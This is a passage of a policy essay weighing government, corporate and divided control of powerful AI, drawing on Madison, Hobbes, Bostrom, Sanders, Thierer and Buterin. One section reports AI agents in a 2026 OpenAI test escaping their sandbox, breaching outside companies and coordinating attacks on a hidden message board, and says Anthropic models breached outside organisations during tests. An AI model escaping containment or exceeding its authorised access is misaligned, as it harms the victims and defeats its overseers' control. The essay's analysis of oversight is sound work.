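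Weingast notes that asymmetries among citizens make their problem hard to solve without central coordination. Breaches rarely hurt everyone equally, and a ruler can persecute one group while rewarding another for not resisting. American slavery is a terrible example. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (2013), Sonia Mittal and Weingast conclude that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Rules that the powerful gain by enforcing may do nothing for people who have no power to punish a breach. If AI left ordinary citizens with little that a government needed from them, more of them could end up in that position.

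Self-enforcing constitutions are also rare. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. Designing good checks for AI is therefore probably harder than copying the American constitution, which has lasted much longer than most.

### Hobbes's objection

Thomas Hobbes opposed dividing power. In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England, he argued that dividing sovereign power dissolves it, because the parts destroy each other. He blamed the war on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared the power to rule. He also used the regress against his opponents, arguing that if a judge can punish the sovereign, the judge becomes the new sovereign and needs another judge above him, without end. Hobbes stopped the regress by leaving whoever was at the top unchecked.

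The worry is reasonable for AI. An automated cyberattack may take minutes. If a general, a court and a committee of Congress must all approve a response, the attack may be over before they do. Requiring joint consent only for the most dangerous uses would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to decide which uses those are, and the bodies could disagree about that too.

Hobbes is less convincing when he assumes that enforcement must come from above. Hurwicz notes that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues agreed with Hobbes about the importance of enforcement but disputed the need for an external sovereign, because members of a group can enforce rules on one another. Gillian Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), likewise reject the habit of equating law with a government able to enforce its rules. *Sovereignty as Exchange of Political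 Property Rights* describes a sovereign as a party to political bargains that no third party enforces. On this view, several holders of power can keep an agreement because each expects to do worse without it.

History doesn't settle the dispute. The American system did break down into civil war over slavery, and the estimated half-life of democratic constitutions is only sixteen years. But the estimate doesn't cover other governments, so it can't show that undivided ones last longer or fight fewer civil wars.

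Hobbes also argued that a monarch's private interest coincides with the public's, because no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or too weak to fight. That was plausible when kings depended on their subjects for taxes and soldiers. AI may end that dependence, and a ruler whose wealth and army came mostly from machines would have much less reason to care how the subjects were doing. The case for an unchecked sovereign is therefore weaker with advanced AI than it was in 1651, even for someone who accepts the rest of Hobbes's reasoning.

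### Public power and private factions

Madison wrote to persuade New Yorkers to accept a stronger national government. His argument therefore counts against unchecked control of AI but is compatible with extensive public control that other bodies can check.

A licensing agency that Congress created, and whose decisions companies could challenge in court, would do fairly well by Madison's standards. Orders that the president could issue alone and keep secret would do badly. State ownership would concentrate power if one minister voted the government's shares and appointed the managers, but it might keep power divided if trustees chosen by different bodies did so instead. How well any of these designs would work in practice is a separate question.

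His argument applies to companies as well. Madison says the policy of setting rival interests against each other runs through all human affairs, "private as well as public". In an earlier essay, *Federalist No. 10* (1787), he claims that a well-constructed union can control the violence of factions, meaning groups, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest goes against other citizens' rights or the good of the community. An AI company trying to escape the law would be a minority faction, and Madison's remedy for those is for the majority to outvote them.

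That remedy needs a government that can enforce the result of the vote. A company with much better AI than the government's might evade or intimidate it, and the government would then have failed at the first of Madison's two tasks. Competition between companies helps, but it meets only some of his conditions. Google has a motive to expose a dangerous project at OpenAI but no legal power to stop it. Competitors could also sell the same tools to the same ministry, and their rivalry would then do little to protect the people the ministry watched.

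Madison relies on the country's size and variety to guard against majority factions. With enough different interests and sects, an unjust majority becomes improbable. The alternative is to give power to an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. Madison calls this precarious because that authority might side with the oppressors or turn against everyone. The same objection would apply to a supposedly impartial AI system that a government assigned to protect minorities.

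Madison assumed that an order from a court or a legislature would reach people who could act on it. A judge who rules against the president relies on officials to obey the judgment, and Congress relies on them to stop spending when it withholds money. Courts and Congress would keep their formal powers but lose much of their ability to enforce their decisions if the government's AI systems took instructions only from the president. Applying Madison's argument to AI therefore means giving both branches some control over the systems, including the ability to inspect them and have them switched off.

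## The case for putting powerful AI under government control

Madison's argument allows a government to take extensive control of AI, provided that other bodies can check the government. People who want such control have different reasons, and they disagree about how far it should go. Most of them say much more about why companies shouldn't hold this power than about who would restrain the government afterwards.

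### Who may decide on war and security

The simplest argument is that in a democracy, voters should choose the people who decide when to go to war, whom to spy on and how much danger the country should accept. Voters don't choose the executives of AI companies and can't remove them. If a company sets the terms on which an army may use its model, its executives are making part of the country's defence policy, however sensible those terms are. The Pentagon argued along these lines against Anthropic in 2026.

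The argument also has supporters on the left. In a June 2026 opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders complains that a handful of billionaires are shaping the future with virtually no democratic input. The journalist Spencer Ackerman gives an example in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he attacks a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting. Under the bill, regulators could block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. But he has a point about Anthropic's role in the drafting, since the company would be helping to set the limit at which the public could stop it.

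The argument from authority supports decisions by elected bodies, which can differ from decisions by the executive. It easily supports a law on armed drones that Congress debated and passed, but it supports a general's secret order only through a long chain of delegation. It relies on elections to keep the guardians in check, and elections do little against uses of AI that stay secret.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

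In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. It believed the test environment had no internet connection. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, escaped through OpenAI's internal network and broke into several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An opinion essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, uses the episode to argue for democratic control of AI.

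The essay says that the agents used a secret message board to leave each other more than 100,000 messages about weaknesses and methods of attack, and that some acted as managers, delegating tasks to others. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic then admitted that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

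This is strong evidence against leaving developers to police themselves. Two of the companies that talk most about safety couldn't keep their software inside their own tests, and one of them learned of an attack after its victim did. These failures are much weaker evidence for government ownership, because a state laboratory would face the same engineering problem and could more easily keep an escape secret. Hugging Face was an independent company with its own reasons to report the attack.

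The essay does recognise the guardian problem. It asks "aligned with whom?" and warns that an AI that perfectly obeyed a dictator or an intelligence agency could still be terrible for humanity. It proposes controlling AI through the physical things it needs, such as chips, land, water, building permits and grid connections. Different public bodies control these, so this approach would spread power more widely than a takeover by one ministry.

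Some company leaders now concede much of the case against private control. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, states that on 30 November Amodei suggested letting the government block the training of models as well as their release. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders asked for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight, Congress had passed no new laws.

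### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The companies assume in their requests that watching a few developers can still contain dangerous AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a harder case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

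A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to make one. A ban on nuclear physics would only have delayed the discovery, and a ban on glass would have left old pieces everywhere. He describes an optimistic scenario in which governments search homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials, and a pessimistic one in which society breaks down.

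His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition, which describes today's world, has three features:

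- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what the group is doing.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

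Bostrom doubts that anyone could change human motives enough to help, so he turns to policing and global governance. Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence, which doesn't work on people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each of them made one attempt and the police stopped 99%, 80 would still succeed.

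He illustrates what policing might then require with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck, AI would interpret the recordings, and human officers would send a drone or the police if something looked suspicious. At $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of its GDP. He argues that global governance is also necessary, because one state that refused to watch its people could endanger everyone, and because states themselves may want to use a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

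Bostrom concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. He adds that a world government would be a single point of failure, with no rival states left to show a better way. Even a system built for emergencies and left switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody could later switch it on. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. But he doubts that governments can wait for proof, since a surveillance system would take years to build and they might get only hours or days of warning.

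Bostrom also offers a partial answer to the guardian problem. Humans and AI would both monitor the officers, and several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate. This resembles Madison's division of power, though Bostrom admits it might not work in practice. A further difficulty is that his argument justifies suppressing only acts that almost everybody opposes, but the cameras would record everything else too.

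Bostrom's reasoning more directly supports a narrower measure for AI. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would need to own DNA synthesis machines. A government could treat the most dangerous AI models the same way by letting people use them on monitored servers but not download them. Officials would then watch a few companies instead of eight billion people. The measure would stop working if dangerous models became cheap enough for anyone to train.

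### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for taking a dangerous technology out of private hands. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it in quantity. The act also restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets. The president kept the power to decide when the armed forces received weapons, and a joint committee of Congress had a right to information about the commission's work.

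Government control has been fairly effective at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Bostrom, writing in 2019, counted only nine nuclear states and knew of no other group believed to have had a nuclear weapon. Government control has been less effective at restraining the people in charge. Most of the scientists who built the bomb favoured international control, but they had little say once the government had taken over nuclear policy. Bostrom also notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases at one point. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave those jobs to separate agencies.

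AI differs in ways that make the precedent less useful. In 1946 the government already owned the bomb, so the act only moved control of it from the military to civilians. Nationalising AI would mean taking working businesses from their owners. Inspectors can also count and guard uranium, whereas a trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. Advanced chips are more like uranium because few companies can make them, but controlling chips doesn't recover a leaked model.

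The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is what a government can do with them at home. A nuclear bomb is almost useless for finding a dissident or breaking a strike, while AI could help with both. The safe custody of nuclear weapons is therefore little evidence that a government would use a monopoly on AI safely.

### Rivalry with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now invests in AI, drew a bolder lesson from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, using the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He argued that AI would become America's most important defence project and that "no startup can handle superintelligence".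 According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also expected American laboratories to leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security.

The government project had not appeared by late 2026. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post by Dubach that checks the forecasts up to May 2026, finds that most of the technical predictions it examined had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The government's intervention over Mythos in June showed that it was willing to give a developer orders, though running a national laboratory would go much further.

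The need for funding is not an obvious reason for a government to take over AI development. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks. That would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly the yearly investment already committed to Stargate, a single private data-centre programme.

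Aschenbrenner's line about startups is a reason to distrust companies, but not a reason to trust the officials who would replace them. The Manhattan Project, his model, is also an awkward precedent for overseeing those officials, because it was kept secret from most of Congress.

### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single project with several competing ones on racing, security and the concentration of power.

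A single project would end most of the racing between Western companies, although teams inside it might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling America's chips could lengthen America's lead, which would allow more time to pause and make a dangerous system safe. But China might pool its own resources in response, and a large government project might be slower and less inventive. Politicians who had created the project to beat China might also find it hard to pause when safety required it.

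The effect on security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might start attacking it earlier. If it grew large enough, it would have more buildings and employees to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would remove the rivals with the expertise and incentive to expose a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the public, and would probably work more closely with the president. Lawmakers could require it to let other companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. But a government can reverse such rules more easily than it can remove competition, and the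 authors have seen no plan that would clearly stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

Their best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, but they call this very uncertain and present the paper as a rough research note.

Bostrom's urn suggests that more projects mean more risk. If each has an independent 5% chance of producing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of five does so is 23% (1 − 0.95^5). But a single project may be riskier than each of the five if it has all their chips and is racing China. A better objection is that Hadshar and Davidson consider several projects tolerable partly because regulation could reduce the racing between them, and Congress had not passed such regulation by December 2026. Continued inaction would weaken their case on safety but would not affect their worry about concentrated power.

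A joint project of several governments might let each watch the others. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea. One note in the series, *AGI and World Government*, warns that the first project to build AGI could itself become a de facto world government, which would bring back Bostrom's single point of failure.

### Public ownership

Sanders focuses instead on who should get the money from AI. He argues that companies built AI from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so the public should own part of the result. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

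Fortune (2026) points out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic aren't profitable, which could make the dividend hard to fund. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund might have to sell shares to pay the public. Selling 5% of its remaining shares every year would reduce a 50% stake to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose voting power as the stake shrank.

Sanders's other aim, democratic control, depends heavily on those votes. A seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. This is the most concrete answer to the guardian problem among these proposals for public ownership, and it meets Madison's condition about appointments fairly well. With half the votes, the commission could block a company's plans but couldn't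 force through its own if the private shareholders united against it.

The plan also has weaknesses. The same seven people would vote half the shares of every large developer, which might make the companies less willing to expose one another. The commission would oversee what companies do but have no authority over an agency that had already bought a model. It would also have to protect the public from AI while the public's payments depended on AI companies doing well. Sanders sharpened that tension on 2 December, when he called AI a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he plans to reintroduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause other advanced systems. Such a bill could make the fund's shares worth much less.

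Critics on the left think half ownership is the wrong amount. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”* (2026) objects that the plan would give the US government a reason to prop up the companies' share prices and would tie the companies to the American military.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a follow-up to his October column, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize AI companies without paying their owners. He rejects the French nationalisations of the 1980s as a model because France paid the owners large sums. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its ownership "a sovereignty question", and he proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Constitution is a serious obstacle, since the Fifth Amendment requires compensation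 when the government takes private property. In 1952 the Supreme Court also stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

Ackerman's choice of the Defense Production Act also worsens the problem of who watches the watchers. He is alarmed that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but the Act gives its powers to the president, who commands that state. A president he trusted might use those powers well, but the next one would inherit control of the companies.

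## The case for leaving AI to competing companies, and the reply that companies need guarding too

Ackerman's plan would leave every later president in control of the AI companies, and Adam Thierer would rather no president had that control. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argues that "hard" and "soft" nationalisation rest on the same premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets and decentralised experiments. He rejects that premise, so the size of the government's stake matters little to him.

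### What competition finds out

Thierer argues on economic grounds that nobody knows in advance which AI designs will work or what people will want from them. Many companies try different things, customers choose among them, and the companies that fail close, which he calls a discovery process. A government that part-owned the industry would have to decide which companies to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses were acceptable. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so a government picking companies at that time would probably have missed them.

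His political argument matters more for the guardian problem. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the agency that set American airline routes and fares, and found it so thoroughly captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it.

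Thierer's best recent example is U.S. Steel. The Trump administration used its special stake in the company's partnership with Nippon Steel to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer fears that officials with similar influence over an AI company would use it to control what the company's models tell people. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *America Doesn’t Need a New East India Company* (2026) argues that even a passive stake, such as the government's stake in Intel, puts pressure on managers, because they want to please both their shareholders and their regulators, and the government is both.

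Another of his examples is less convincing. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), threatened to revoke broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. This shows that officials can threaten speech even in a fully private industry, so keeping AI companies private would not remove the danger.

Thierer's history of communications is also selective. The internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department paid for. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* describes how Congress, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, told the FCC to find and open chokepoints that were blocking competition, many of them controlled by established companies. Competition in that market depended partly on the FCC, which took more than 100 actions to open those chokepoints.

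He accepts some regulation, if it applies generally, and he would accept broad-based taxes. But he writes about the state as an owner and a regulator, and hardly at all as a customer. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, opposes government stakes on much the same grounds, though its members have an obvious interest in the outcome.

### Customers can leave

The simplest reason to prefer private power to public power is that it is easier to switch companies than governments. Someone who dislikes one chatbot can use another tomorrow, but someone who dislikes the police can't hire different ones, and emigrating is expensive. A manifesto from the venture capital firm a16z describes the general principle as market discipline, in which a seller either changes or goes out of business when buyers stay away.

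Governments can also change the rules that bind them, whereas a company that breaks the law risks being tried in courts it doesn't control. Vahan Roth, in GIS Reports' *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, observes that politicians can exempt themselves from laws that apply to companies and can suspend basic liberties in an emergency.

Being able to switch companies protects the buyer, but in surveillance the buyer usually isn't the person at risk. Computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discusses "Catch and Revoke", a programme that the State Department was reported in March 2025 to have launched. It uses AI to help review the social media posts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. If the software misreads a student's post as support for terrorism, the student can't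 cancel the contract, because the customer is the State Department, which may be satisfied with software that flags too many people.

### Encryption and models that refuse

Some libertarians trust neither governments nor companies to keep their promises, so they rely on technical design instead. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, a May 2026 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the whistleblower Edward Snowden's advice to build systems without "a head that the state can point a gun at".

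End-to-end encryption comes close to this. The sender's device scrambles a message with a key, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. A company that carries the message but has no key can't read it, so a corrupt employee can't leak its contents and a court can't make the company hand them over. This answers the regress of watchers by removing the guard's access, so nobody has to watch him.

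Encryption protects only part of what a government can learn. It hides what people write, but generally not who contacted whom and when. The Nation argues that the content often adds relatively little, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, as saying "We kill people based on metadata." Encryption also does nothing about cameras in the street, or about records that a company needs to read to provide its service. A keynote speech published by Signal, whose encrypted messaging app Snowden recommends, warns campaigners against simply repeating their strategy from the fight over encryption in the 1990s. AI has given companies a reason to collect more data.

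The other half of the proposal is to build AI models that refuse to violate people's rights. Dean Ball, who wrote the first draft of the Trump administration's AI policy agenda, describes such a safeguard in Reason. A model working for the Pentagon could check whether each request amounted to domestic mass surveillance, and refuse if it did.

This is much weaker than encryption. Anyone with the right training can check a cipher's mathematics, but nobody can yet predict a model's behaviour from its code. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs a consulting firm that researches AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), told Reason that Anthropic wouldn't have needed its dispute with the Pentagon if it had solved alignment. A model can also refuse only the misuse it recognises. An agency could divide the surveillance of a city into a million requests, each of which identifies a single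 face and looks like ordinary police work.

Ball still wants superintelligence to "live in private hands". He fears that if only the government could use it, the gap in power between the government and the public would become permanent. He would also worry that a corrupt system working for the government was controlling what he read. This is a good argument for letting the public have powerful AI, but it doesn't settle what the government may do with its own AI.

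### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the libertarians' fear of concentrated power but not all of their faith in markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) says that maximising profit won't automatically lead to the technologies people should want. He proposes deliberately speeding up some technologies, an approach he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

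The reasoning starts from the balance between attack and defence. Where attacking is easy, people need a protector, and the protector may stay in charge for good. Where defending is easy, they can look after themselves. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country with very little central power to survive among stronger neighbours. He wants technology to do for other places what the mountains did for the Swiss:

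- clean indoor air and fast vaccine production, so that a pandemic doesn't lead to compulsory measures;
- computers that are hard to hack, which leave governments with less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of hackers;
- zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of cryptography that lets someone prove she is a citizen without revealing which citizen she is;
- tools such as Community Notes, which help users judge claims online without a central censor.

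In his follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues against Bostrom's surveillance tags on the grounds that the central authority is often the source of the risk. Militaries are, in his view, the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, yet a government that passes safety rules will by default exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. Strict rules could therefore fail to cover the most dangerous projects.

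The objection he takes most seriously is that defensive technology might take decades to build, while some people expect AI to match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later. His first response is legal liability for people who use AI, as well as those who develop it or offer it as a service. He even suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over to do catastrophic harm, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

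If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a weekly permission. Each signature would apply to every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down a single disfavoured company, but they could still threaten to shut down everybody. Even Buterin, one of the best-known advocates of decentralisation, proposes central control for an emergency, though he divides it among three bodies.

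His scheme also depends on distinguishing defensive technology from offensive technology, and he admits the boundary is unclear. His picture of a well-defended city in 2042 includes software that analyses social media for signs of an outbreak, and the same software could look for signs of a protest. Air filters and vaccines protect people from disease but not from their own government. Of the tools on his list, cryptography protects people most against a hostile state, but it has the gaps described above.

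In February 2026 Buterin applied his principle to the military. According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Anthropic as Pentagon Threatens AI Takeover*, he wrote that in an ideal world, anyone working on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would get only open-weights models, which anybody can download. That would end the state's advantage in models, but the state would still have more computers, more data and the drones.

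### Companies that have governed

Critics of the market case reply that private power also needs guards. One complaint is that few companies compete at the frontier. Only five American model developers signed the White House accord. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round, a sum few newcomers could match. It also calculates that Big Tech spent an average of $226,000 on lobbying per day that Congress sat in early 2026. Many countries have no domestic developer, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* (2026) describes smaller powers struggling with American and Chinese companies just to have commercial AI available within their borders.

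New companies can still compete, however. Buterin noted in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a top-quality model for only $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and the cost of buying chips, but it suggests that catching up costs less than advancing the field.

Critics point to the East India Company, a private business that taxed and judged millions of people in India during the 18th century and raised armies there. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) compares today's technology companies to the East India Company and calls them the "AI Raj" because they are taking over public functions.

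Free-market writers use the same company to argue the opposite. *America Doesn't Need a New East India Company* treats it as a warning about mixing state and business. The Company traded under an exclusive government charter. When it ran into trouble, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and, in 1773, gave it a monopoly on selling tea in the American colonies and exempted that tea from duty in Britain. This undercut colonial merchants and helped provoke the Boston Tea Party. Parliament also appointed a governor-general to fix the Company's mismanagement, and later impeached him for abuses. Adam Smith considered it a "strange absurdity" that the Company's directors treated ruling a territory as a sideline to trade.

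Both readings are partly right. A chartered monopoly is poor evidence about what competing companies would do, but the charter doesn't explain how the Company came to rule. Its agent, Robert Clive, defeated local forces, and in 1765 he got a weakened Mughal emperor to grant the right to collect taxes. He had no mandate from the Company's directors, but they kept what he had won. The British Crown didn't take over the government of India until 1858. A company can evidently acquire the powers of a state where the existing state is too weak to stop it, and removing those powers can take generations.

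The usual answer is that AI companies can't arrest anyone, conscript anyone or collect taxes, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's article adds that they hold no territory. This is correct today, and the difference is large. A company that knows everything about a person can raise her prices or close her account, while a government with the same information can put her in prison. The answer would weaken if a company came to control robots or hacking tools that the government couldn't match. The more immediate worry is what companies sell to governments.

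### Clearview, Google and Microsoft

Companies sell AI tools and personal data to the government. Reason reports that the military used AI tools from the data-analysis company Palantir to plan the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the government uses them to track undocumented immigrants. Data brokers sell personal records to American agencies. Venkatasubramanian adds that courts have issued warrants for recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers, which people bought for their own homes.

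Clearview AI shows how competition, which Thierer praises as a discovery process, can make this worse. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that the start-up had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other sites, and was selling police a tool that could identify a stranger from one picture. The company claimed that over 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. Google's chairman had said in 2011 that his company was holding back such a technology because people could use it in a very bad way. Google's restraint left room for a smaller company with fewer scruples, which found that police would buy the tool.

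The large platforms told Clearview to stop copying photographs from their sites, but it carried on. An Illinois privacy law had more effect. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under that law, and in a 2022 settlement Clearview agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the country, or to the police in Illinois for five years. Police elsewhere could keep buying, which left governments as Clearview's main market.

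Google's restraint didn't last either. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it gave up a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The newsletter article *Who Controls Military AI* recounts that Google also adopted principles ruling out work on weapons and surveillance, then removed that pledge in February 2025. The pledge had covered surveillance only where it violated international norms. Google's executives partly attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI. The employees' protest hadn't stopped the Pentagon's drone project, which continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

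Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military provide the best evidence for leaving AI to competing companies. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In September, after an internal review, the company cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, although no court had ordered it to and the unit was a valuable customer.

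Even so, Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it what its customer was doing. It said it hadn't looked at the unit's data, out of respect for customers' privacy. That is a good policy for most customers, but it makes a usage restriction hard to enforce. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers before the cut-off and planned to store them with Amazon. Microsoft was also refusing a foreign government, whereas an American company that refuses Washington is refusing a customer that can impose export controls on it.

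### A government that can choose its supplier

Having several suppliers helps to expose abuses, since only one company has to notice and report them. But it also makes refusals less effective, because a government can get a tool unless every capable company refuses to supply it. Suppose five companies could supply a surveillance system and each is 80% likely to turn the work down, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 33% (0.8^5), so the government has a 67% chance of finding a willing seller. If each were 90% likely to refuse, the government would still have a 41% chance.

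Real companies don't decide independently, and their influence on each other can make refusal more or less likely. When one refuses, the contract becomes available to its rivals, as happened after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Companies might instead agree to refuse together, but such an agreement among competitors could break antitrust law.

Pentagon officials seem to understand that a supplier has more leverage when it has few competitors. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained in March 2026 that the department depended on "this one provider" with policy preferences of its own. By his account, Anthropic's conditions were a problem because the department had few alternatives. More competition would have made those conditions easier to ignore.

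A single dominant supplier would not be a safe guardian either, because a government has the most reason to control a company it cannot do without. ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* describes regulatory capture in reverse, in which the state captures companies whose technology has become critical. Competition among AI companies did not prevent American export controls from taking Mythos offline in June, after which The Economist's editorial *AI has granted America new power* (2026) concluded that the American government could decide who may use the technology.

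Competition does protect the public in other ways, by making it harder for officials to keep the best models to themselves and by giving journalists, lawyers and opposition parties tools of their own. Roth imagines private groups using AI to monitor government abuses and appeal against official decisions, although he thinks companies are more likely to put no limits on what they share with governments.

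Clearview's settlement bound only Clearview, so the Illinois police could still buy face recognition from another company. A law restricting the police would have applied whichever company they chose.

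## The case for dividing control so that no single body holds it

People who want to divide control of AI rely on outside bodies such as legislatures and courts because they don't expect a government or a company to restrain itself. Amodei took this position in June 2026, writing that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needed checks. A law that binds the police whichever company they buy from, for example, needs a legislature to pass it and a court to enforce it.

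### Amodei's checks on the state

Amodei's boldest proposal concerns fully autonomous weapons, especially the systems that would coordinate them. He suggests giving a court or legal review panel control of an "off switch", having developers train the weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, or both.

The switch and the training would fail in different ways. A switch could stop a badly trained weapon, but the judges would first have to learn that something was wrong, and the weapon would have to receive their signal. An engineer must decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it stops, an enemy can disable the whole fleet by jamming its radios. If it keeps going, a general planning a coup can block the court's signal and carry on. A trained restraint needs no signal, but it depends on whoever did the training. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein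 and Winter, 2026) asks how anyone could be confident that an enemy wouldn't exploit legal limits built into military AI, and nobody has a good answer yet.

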